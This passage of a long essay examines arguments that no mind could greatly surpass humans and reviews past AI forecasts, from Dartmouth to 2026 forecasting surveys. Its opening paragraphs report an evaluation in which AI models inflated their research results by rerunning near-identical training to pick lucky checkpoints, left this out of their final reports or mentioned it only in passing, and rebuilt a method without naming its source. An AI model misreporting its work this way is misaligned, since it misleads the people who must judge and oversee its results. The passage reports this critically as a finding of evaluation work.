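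GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over an already strong method, while Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's figure would be 35% on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower, and Owen and Bye found only 15% when they compared results after similar running times. Sol's improvement also seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models exaggerated their results. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the true level on average. Fable 5's working notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned them only in passing,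 and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully, which reduces the time the models save. Such reruns would also be a serious problem for a mind that improved itself without supervision, because it could mistake lucky results for progress and build on them.

This was one test against one human method, and it was demanding because that method, SDPO, was already a published success. Many human researchers with the same time and computing power would also have failed to match SDPO, and a fairer comparison would include their failures.

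Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they did not match its results. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out an idea is still difficult for these models, even when they don't have to come up with it.

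*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar difficulties in two case studies. Agents spent six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research.

In 2002, Yudkowsky described stages in the shift from human-driven to AI-driven improvement. These results fit well with the stage in which AI has taken over a significant part of the work, but progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. In the next stage, people and AI make roughly the same kinds of improvements, but people are better at it or can put in more time. Progress towards that stage may be hard to track from task success rates alone, because an agent can get much better at carrying out research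 tasks without getting better at choosing which research to do.

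## Arguments that no mind could be much better than ours

The advantages described so far matter little if something other than evolution keeps all minds near our level. People have looked for such a limit in logic, mathematics, the nature of explanation and the tasks themselves. Several of their arguments are good, but most establish too little to rule out a superior mind.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions with rules for deriving statements from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. For any such system S, Gödel could construct a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, S would contradict itself. So a consistent S cannot prove G, which makes G true.

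Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this result to argue that minds are not machines. A machine has finitely many types of operation, so we could write down everything it does as a formal system. The machine cannot prove that system's G, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Adding G to the machine doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has its own G.

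The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a variant, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes in four steps. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, so F does not capture all my reasoning.

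Both arguments depend on people knowing that their own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's proof shows that if S is consistent, then G is true. A machine running S can prove this too. To outdo the machine by concluding that G is true, a person has to know that S is consistent, where S is supposed to be the person's own mind. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

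Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them. A truly inconsistent system could prove anything, and people do not believe just anything. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that a contradiction might lie so deep in someone's beliefs that nobody notices it. The same article describes a sentence devised by the philosopher C. H. Whiteley: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that does not make them superior to him.

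Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that Lucas tacitly treats a program on a real computer as logically omniscient, meaning that it instantly knows everything that follows from its assumptions. Neither people nor AIs are logically omniscient. A real program can guess, make mistakes and accept a statement on good evidence, and it can repeat Gödel's reasoning about a simpler system as a logician does.

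Even if Lucas is right, his argument does not refute the possibility claim. He asked whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and he granted that machines are "undoubtedly superior" in some respects. A machine that could never assert one peculiar sentence might still be far better than us at medicine or engineering. His argument would rule out Good's ultraintelligent machine if we take literally the requirement that it surpass people in *all* intellectual activities. It would also refute any approach claim that a computer will be able to do everything a person can. It has no bearing on a superior mind that is not a computer.

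### No best mind for every possible world

Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that any two methods of searching for good solutions perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method that does better than random search on some problems must therefore do worse, on average, on the rest.

For example, suppose three plots of land lie in a row, and each may or may not contain gold, which gives eight possible worlds. Two miners, Ann and Bob, can each dig two plots, and both start with the left one. If Ann finds gold there, she digs the middle plot next; if not, she digs the right one. Bob does the opposite. We can count how many plots with gold each miner would find across all eight worlds.

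| Worlds | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Six in which gold and bare ground form unbroken stretches | 7 | 5 |
| Two in which they alternate | 1 | 3 |
| All eight | 8 | 8 |

Neither miner is better on average over all possible worlds, but real gold tends to occur in seams. If 90% of the places they dig are of the first kind, and the worlds within each kind are equally common, Ann will find an average of 1.1 plots of gold per site and Bob 0.9. So Ann is the better miner anywhere that resembles the Earth.

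Bruce Edmonds used the theorems to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues observe that this result barely constrains future AI, although it seems at first to exclude AI entirely. The result does not rule out a program that beats every human in every situation a human would ever encounter.

In 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet similarly concluded from the theorems that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that people can function on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth. People would fail in a universe where the future had no describable relation to the past, but they don't need to function in one.

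The theorems also leave out speed, because Wolpert and Macready count only how many different places a method has searched. By that measure, a mind that searched exactly as we do, but a thousand times faster, would be no better than ours, even though we would consider it much better.

So the theorems rule out only a mind that is best in every conceivable world. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises the more worrying possibility that a stronger theorem might show intelligence is very hard to generalise even across most ordinary environments. Institutions and people with computers are more general than individuals, but they still have blind spots, which might be signs of such a limit. Nobody has proved such a theorem. If someone did, it would mainly be a problem for approaches that rely on one system learning to do everything. A large collection of specialised systems might get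 around it.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) questions whether there is any single quantity in which a mind could be superior. It finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book: the ability to do the cognitive tasks people do, a general quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. Showing that a machine is skilled at prediction and planning doesn't show that it can do the cognitive tasks people do. This is a fair criticism of arguments that switch between meanings, including some for an intelligence explosion. But the claim that a mind could be much better than ours in a specified respect doesn't require a single measure of intelligence.

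### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers". A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, so other computers can improve on it only in speed or memory. Deutsch thinks people crossed a similar threshold when they became able to create explanations. If so, no alien or machine could have an explanation that people could not understand. Other minds could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can improve both with computers and notebooks.

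This view allows for minds vastly superior to ours. A mind that thought like a good scientist but a thousand times faster would get through a forty-year career in about two weeks. Memory matters just as much. Anthropic's first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Someone who read a line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need more than six years to finish it, and would have forgotten most of it by the end. A person could understand each line but couldn't hold the whole proof in mind.

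Universality is also a poor guide to what is practical. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any computation, including the workings of a better mind. But if that mind performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, the rough figure given earlier for a brain, a person doing one operation a second would need about 630 million years to reproduce one second of its thought.

Two universal minds can also differ in which ideas they try first. A mathematician and a beginner could both eventually find a certain proof, but the mathematician would find it much sooner. Deutsch could reply that the mathematician knows more, and that the beginner can acquire the same knowledge. But a mind built differently might have better instincts about where to look, and a person might need more than a lifetime to acquire them. I know of no argument from universality that rules this out.

 

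If Deutsch is right, other minds could still surpass ours in speed, memory and everything that follows from them, but they couldn't understand things that we never could. Deutsch also claimed in 2012, as cited by Armstrong and colleagues, that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of how knowledge is created. Whether that claim is true is a separate question from whether a superior mind is possible or whether people are universal explainers.

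### Learning to be human may be intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that cognition may be a form of computation and that a computer could therefore have it in principle. They deny that anyone can get there in practice by machine learning, and offer a mathematical proof.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that satisfies

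Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a humanlike behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin. For example, if 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be humanlike, the program only has to do noticeably better than 1%. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time.

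The proof connects this task to a known hard problem. We are given examples labelled 0 or 1 and promised that either a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We must work out which is true. Unless a widely believed conjecture is wrong, this is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. But if Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could solve the problem quickly by running the method on the examples and testing the result on new ones. So Ingenia cannot have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built within the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but fails under careful testing.

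Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof makes a mistaken assumption about the data. The proof requires a method that works on any data an efficient program could generate, but Ingenia needs one that works on human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

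Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would make it intractable to learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which machines have learned to do, or even to tell bright images from dark ones. The proof does establish that some patterns look learnable but cannot be learned quickly by any method, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it contains patterns of the hard kind. One candidate is the output of people following complicated algorithms. But people usually need pen and paper for that, and if the data include their intermediate steps, the learning problem may become easy. A repair would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method suit some kinds of data better than others. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour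 unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

This reply seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the proof covers all possible data, but we only need to learn from the data that actually exist. A repaired version would count against the approach of learning to behave like people from examples of their behaviour, and against any forecast date that relies on it. But a superior mind need not be humanlike. Chess programs, for example, became better than every human without learning to choose the moves a human would.

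### Organisations as superior minds

According to Sotala, James Bach accepts that something can be much better than an individual human, but argues that it already exists. Bach regards companies, governments, churches and universities as intelligent agents more powerful than any person. He thinks artificial general intelligence would give these organisations more power of the kind they already have, without changing anything fundamental.

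Sotala answers that an organisation has only some of the advantages a digital mind could have. It can do more at once by hiring more people, but it cannot make any of them think faster. It can reduce individual bias through practices such as peer review, but it can develop other biases, such as groupthink. It cannot design new mental modules. As it grows, it becomes less efficient, and small interest groups within it may divert it from its original goals.

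Part of the inefficiency comes from the number of pairs of people who might need to talk to each other. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. Organisations cope by dividing into departments, but then people in one department don't know what the others are doing.

Adding people also does not always produce better thinking. In 1999 Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move and voted on it. Strong young players advised the team, and it played well, but Kasparov won.

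Bach's argument does not count against any of the three claims. If organisations are minds, they prove the possibility claim for many tasks, and if they are not, they are a tougher standard of comparison. Bach may well be right that powerful AI will first strengthen existing organisations, since they are the ones that can afford it. But this depends on people continuing to direct the work. An organisation whose members were all fast digital minds would have advantages that no human organisation has had.

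### Tasks with little room at the top

In noughts and crosses, a careful player can always force a draw, so no opponent, however intelligent, can beat one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that some important real tasks also leave little room to improve on skilled people. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

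Forecasting has a ceiling because some events are partly a matter of chance, and a good forecaster is already very close to it. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% and expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone who says 60% expects 0.22, and someone who has no idea and says 50% gets 0.25.

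However, the ceiling depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the 70% is an average over two kinds of case, where two thirds have a 90% chance and one third have a 30% chance. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart expects a score of 0.13. People may be close to the limit of what anyone could predict from the news they have time to read, but far from the limit for a mind that could read everything.

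Models were close to the best human forecasters by late 2025. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute where lower scores are better, a group of forecasters with outstanding records scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that models would draw level in late 2026, with a range from the end of 2025 to the start of 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that machines will get far ahead of people, so drawing level would not refute them. To test their view, we would need to see whether models keep improving after they pass the best forecasters or level off just ahead of them.

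Models have already beaten ordinary people at persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people answer quiz questions while either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding tried to talk them into a particular answer. People went along with the model about 68% of the time and with the human persuaders about 60% of the time. When the model argued for wrong answers, the quiz takers earned less, so it persuaded them against their own interests, if only in a small way.

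The human persuaders were not professionals, and persuading someone to give up a few pence on a quiz is different from persuading them to hand over their savings. People can also refuse to listen, which limits any persuader. But a model can hold a million conversations at once, and a small advantage in each could matter a great deal in an election. The low-ceiling argument does limit the possibility claim, but only for the quality of a single attempt, and it has to be made separately for each task. It doesn't rule out minds that do the same work faster, more cheaply and on a much larger scale.

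### The limits that physics sets

Physics sets a firm limit on the speed of computation. A system with energy E can go through at most 2E/(πħ) distinct steps a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all its mass were available as energy, E = mc² would be about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit would be about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Such a computer would explode as it worked. For a computer made of ordinary matter, Sotala gives Lloyd's limit as 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

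| System | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| Brain, counting each synaptic signal as one operation | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Estimates for simulating a brain in full detail | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, at the limit | 10⁴⁰ |
| One kilogram with all its mass available as energy | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

The limit for ordinary matter is 10¹⁵ times higher than even the highest estimate for the brain. The comparison is loose, because Lloyd's operations are changes to single bits, and one arithmetic operation may take thousands of those. But even after correcting for this, the limit is more than a hundred billion times higher.

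Heat sets a much lower limit on conventional computers. Erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a device running on the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. This is about 300,000 times the estimated number of synaptic signals in the brain per second, and each signal may involve more than one bit, so the brain could be much closer to this limit than to Lloyd's. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle exceed the heat limit. A machine can also use far more than 20 watts. A one-gigawatt power station supplies as much power as 50 million brains use.

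We can't tell from these figures how much more intelligent a mind could be, because extra computation may bring smaller and smaller gains. If each tenfold increase improved a mind by one equal step, a factor of 10¹⁵ would improve it by only fifteen steps. Whether that is a lot depends on the size of a step. If one step were the difference between an average chess player and a good one, a mind fifteen steps up would be too far ahead of a person for any useful comparison.

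## What past forecasts of AI got wrong

People have been predicting when machines will think for about seventy years, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Most of the famous forecasts failed, but in different ways. Some had the wrong method, some had only the wrong date, and several recent ones failed because AI reached the predicted milestone sooner than the forecasters expected. Critics of AI often overlook these differences and treat the record as one long failure.

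### The first promises

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College working on "artificial intelligence", a term their proposal introduced. Its first paragraph makes claims about possibility, approach and timing. They conjectured that a machine can in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Their approach was to describe each feature precisely enough for a machine to follow the description. They thought a well-chosen group could make a "significant advance" in one summer on at least one of four problems: using language, forming concepts, solving problems that only humans could then solve, and getting machines to improve themselves.

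Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge the 1955 Dartmouth proposal as a reader at the time would have, and found it sensible. Some of the organisers had built computers or programming languages. They had divided the problem into parts, and they knew that a machine could not try every possibility. Computers already did calculations that had once required highly skilled people, so there was no strong reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder. But the organisers should have worried more about the hardware. Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory (about nine kilobytes), so anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that the brain wastes nearly all its capacity.

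The timing claim was wrong by decades, although the proposal promised less than people often remember. The approach also failed. The organisers could capture part of their understanding of a concept in a formal model, and they assumed the rest would follow. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet completed any of the four tasks. Today's models converse fluently and solve hard mathematical problems, but they learned to do so from examples, without the precise descriptions the proposal called for. It would also have been wrong to conclude from the missed date that machines would never use language.

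In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written an early program for proving theorems, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years later, so chess took about four times as long as they had predicted. They had wanted programs to use rules of thumb as people do, but Deep Blue relied heavily on searching around 200 million positions a second. Their theorem forecast is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as important.

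In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. All these dates passed without such a machine, and robots still fail at most household tasks. At least one of the more specific forecasts of 1958, the one about chess, came true, though late. The broader forecasts were much further off. Simon and Minsky seem to have assumed from early success at logic and games that the rest of intelligence would be about equally difficult.

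### Dreyfus and the limits of digital machines

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in 1965 in *Alchemy and AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Throughout the field, he saw early success and lofty claims followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He correctly predicted that the enthusiasm of the time would end the same way. He explained that the programs of the day followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and nobody knew how to write rules for working out what a sentence means from its context. Nor did anyone know how to write rules for recognising objects, which people do through processes they are not aware of.

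Armstrong and colleagues consider these predictions astoundingly good for 1965, especially since Dreyfus had no background in AI. They also think readers at the time had fair reasons to reject the paper, since an outsider was contradicting the people who knew the field best. Some details were less impressive. For example, Dreyfus thought decent chess programs were a long way off, but he lost to one in 1967.

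Dreyfus's larger mistake was to extend a good argument about existing programs to all digital computers. He suggested that they might be near their limits, and that researchers would eventually have to consider non-digital machines. This follows only if every digital machine has to work by rules that somebody has written down. Neural networks run on ordinary digital computers and now cope well with ambiguity and context, though nobody wrote the rules for them. Dreyfus's defenders could say he was right that intelligence needs something other than explicit rules, but digital computers turned out to be able to imitate it.

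Dreyfus was right about one approach and wrong about many others, most of which nobody had tried yet. He did not rule out machines with minds, since a non-digital machine could have one.

### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech and text recognition, relied more on trends than on impressions of how hard the problems were. He extrapolated the exponential improvement of computer hardware and described what people would do with the machines. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) includes a long list of forecasts for 2009.

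Armstrong and colleagues divided the list into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them in random order. A forecast counted as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 assessments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and the volunteers could not classify 11%. Thus 42% of the assessments were true or weakly true, or 48% excluding the unclassified ones. A second group of volunteers, working without random assignment, was harsher and rated 57% of the statements false or weakly false.

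Kurzweil's own reviews were far more favourable. He counted 102 of 108 forecasts as correct in one review (94%) and 127 of 147 in another (86%).

A rate of 42% is better than it sounds, because many of the forecasts were specific. One said that people would be combining unused computing power on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. The hardware trends largely continued, so many of the failures presumably came from misjudging how soon people would put the hardware to use. Kurzweil rated his forecasts higher than the volunteers did, which is a reason to trust his trend lines more than his judgement, since a forecaster who believes that 94% of his forecasts came true has little reason to improve his method.

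### The 2002 paper's bet on design

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that AI mainly needed faster computers. He imagined engineers who did not understand addition and tried to build "Artificial Addition" by storing every sum as a separate fact. A table for adding two 32-bit numbers would need 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion. In his story, hopeful futurists blame the project's failure on a lack of computing power, but the real problem is that the engineers don't understand how addition works.

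His own approach was to work out the parts of a mind and design them to fit together. The first version might be "complete but imbecilic", but it would provide a framework for further development. He called the search for a single principle behind intelligence "physics envy". Neural networks were among his examples of methods that researchers liked because they could use them without building anything else first. He allowed that they might be useful tools early in a project, but not that they could replace a mind designed as a whole.

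Trained neural networks came to dominate AI, and developers made them far more capable largely by using more data and computing power. That approach is much closer to what the futurists in Yudkowsky's story wanted than to what he recommended.

Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks can learn any problem with a "sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power". Roughly, a network can learn a task if small changes keep improving its performance and there is enough computing power to make them all. As computers improved, more tasks met this condition. Yudkowsky also noted that a program could detect the regularities in a huge table of sums and deduce the rule behind them. He did not expect a similar process to achieve as much with language as it has.

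Early AI programs often stored knowledge as a network of labelled symbols, with links such as "hamburger is a food". Yudkowsky argued that if someone replaced all the labels with random names, nobody could work out whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". He concluded that symbols need to be connected to something like sight or touch. But a language model starts in almost the same position, because each token is an arbitrary number, and models that learned almost entirely from text can tell you a great deal about hamburgers and chairs. Yudkowsky may still have been right about the old programs, since a few thousand handwritten links contain far less information than trillions of words of text.

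Other parts of his view have held up better. He expected AI to develop from a primitive general intelligence into a complex one, and early language models did do many things badly before later ones did them well. He may also have been right that intelligence needs many specialised parts, since training can create parts that nobody designed. Developers now surround models with separate memory, tools and proof checkers, which is a modest version of a designed system. The approach he favoured has so far been less successful than training, but nobody has shown that a designed mind could not work. The advantages he listed for minds in general never depended on that approach, which is a good reason to keep the claims separate.

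### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

People tend to remember the most striking forecasts, so famous cases may give a distorted picture. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had found by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range.

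The predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years, even excluding the seven after 2100. Some of this spread comes from combining forecasts made decades apart. If one person in 1965 and another in 2005 both said "in twenty years", their dates would be forty years apart. But gaps of fifty years were common, and forecasts that far apart cannot all be nearly right.

Thirty-four of the 95 forecasts placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A common explanation is that this is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far away for anyone to check during the forecaster's career. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. However, this habit is not evidence of when AI will come. If people always predict AI in twenty years, those who do so twenty years before it arrives will be right by luck.

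Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan, so they rejected the idea.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated it in 2014. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that it came from misreading a spreadsheet. One column recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one possible entry. Armstrong and Sotala treated the 62 predictions with this label as the experts' and the other 33 as everyone else's. But the label seems to have meant that an expert gave an opinion without further reasons, or that a non-expert relied on experts, and no column recorded who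 was an expert.

As a result, five people, including Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both groups. The journalist Darrach counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Repeated names made up only a little over 10% of the data, and being an expert did overlap with the label, but the comparison was too muddled to support the conclusion. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown by occupation.

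| Forecasters | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although the numbers in each are small. People trying to build general intelligence expected it soonest. They might know more than the others, or people who expect AI soon may be more likely to choose that work. The table doesn't show which group was more accurate. The original comparison didn't either, because two groups with similar forecasts can both be right or both be wrong. The claim that expertise is useless for this kind of forecast depends on the mistaken column, so people should stop citing the study for it. The study's other findings, that forecasters disagree widely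 and tend to favor dates about twenty years away, don't depend on that column.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Katja Grace later led large surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers gave a combined 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They expected machines to match people at writing high-school essays by about 2026 and at driving trucks by 2027. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays by the end of 2022, but truck driving has proved harder to automate.

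The forecasts for the larger goal then changed quickly. A 2022 survey put the 50% point at about 2060, and a survey of 2,778 researchers a year later put it at 2047, thirteen years earlier. The answers also depended heavily on the wording. Researchers who were asked in 2023 about automating every occupation, rather than every task, gave 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the gap of almost seventy years suggests that many of the researchers had no settled view.

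Tournaments allow a better test, because they ask about events whose outcomes will soon be known. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held one with 169 people, some experts in a relevant field and the rest "superforecasters", who had been extremely accurate in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

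| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models helped to cause all four outcomes, so it is fairer to say that each group made one large mistake than four separate ones. The superforecasters' mistake was larger. If the outcomes had been independent, their figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, compared with about 1 in 500 for the experts' figures.

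The gold medal also involved some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that Google's and OpenAI's models solved the same five problems out of six, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If the exam had included two very hard problems, the models might have missed gold, but they would still have far exceeded what most forecasters expected in 2022.

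The same forecasters overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. They expected machines to be capturing at least 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk, so it is little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to believe.

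A group that expected rapid progress did better on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on forecasts that 421 people made around the end of 2024. Half of them expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
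| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

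Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and one was too high. A new OpenAI model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% while the survey was still open, which made that question easier for people who answered late. The revenue question was harder because its starting figure was months out of date. Even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, people who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19 billion. These results count against the idea that forecasters are always too cautious about AI.

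The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one since it announced the prizes in 2000. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of more than 330 experts how likely AI was to solve one of the problems, or substantially help to. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert in August and September 2025 put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an overview of the panel's first results, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that the great majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about.

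In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, to illustrate how hard it is to predict when someone will have a new insight. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code long, and that two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

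The panel's question has not been formally settled. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before recognising it. Because of this rule, Dan Mayland, the superforecaster, gave only 2% for 2027, though he gave 40% for 2030. Anyone who gave a low figure because of the rule may have judged the mathematics correctly.

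Other experts gave reasons that look much worse now. One wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this kind of creative mathematics "at all", and several thought it would take entirely new architectures. Like Dreyfus, they had good evidence about what existing systems could not do, but they underestimated what people would achieve by developing the same approach. The optimists were also partly wrong. Many relied on a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was within about a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Later reports identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. The Riemann hypothesis, a different problem, was proved 22 months after his statement, with a competitor's model.

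A more recent forecast was nearly reached while the panel was still answering. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the panel predicted the length of the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks later, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. In the same survey, experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and superforecasters changed their forecasts more.

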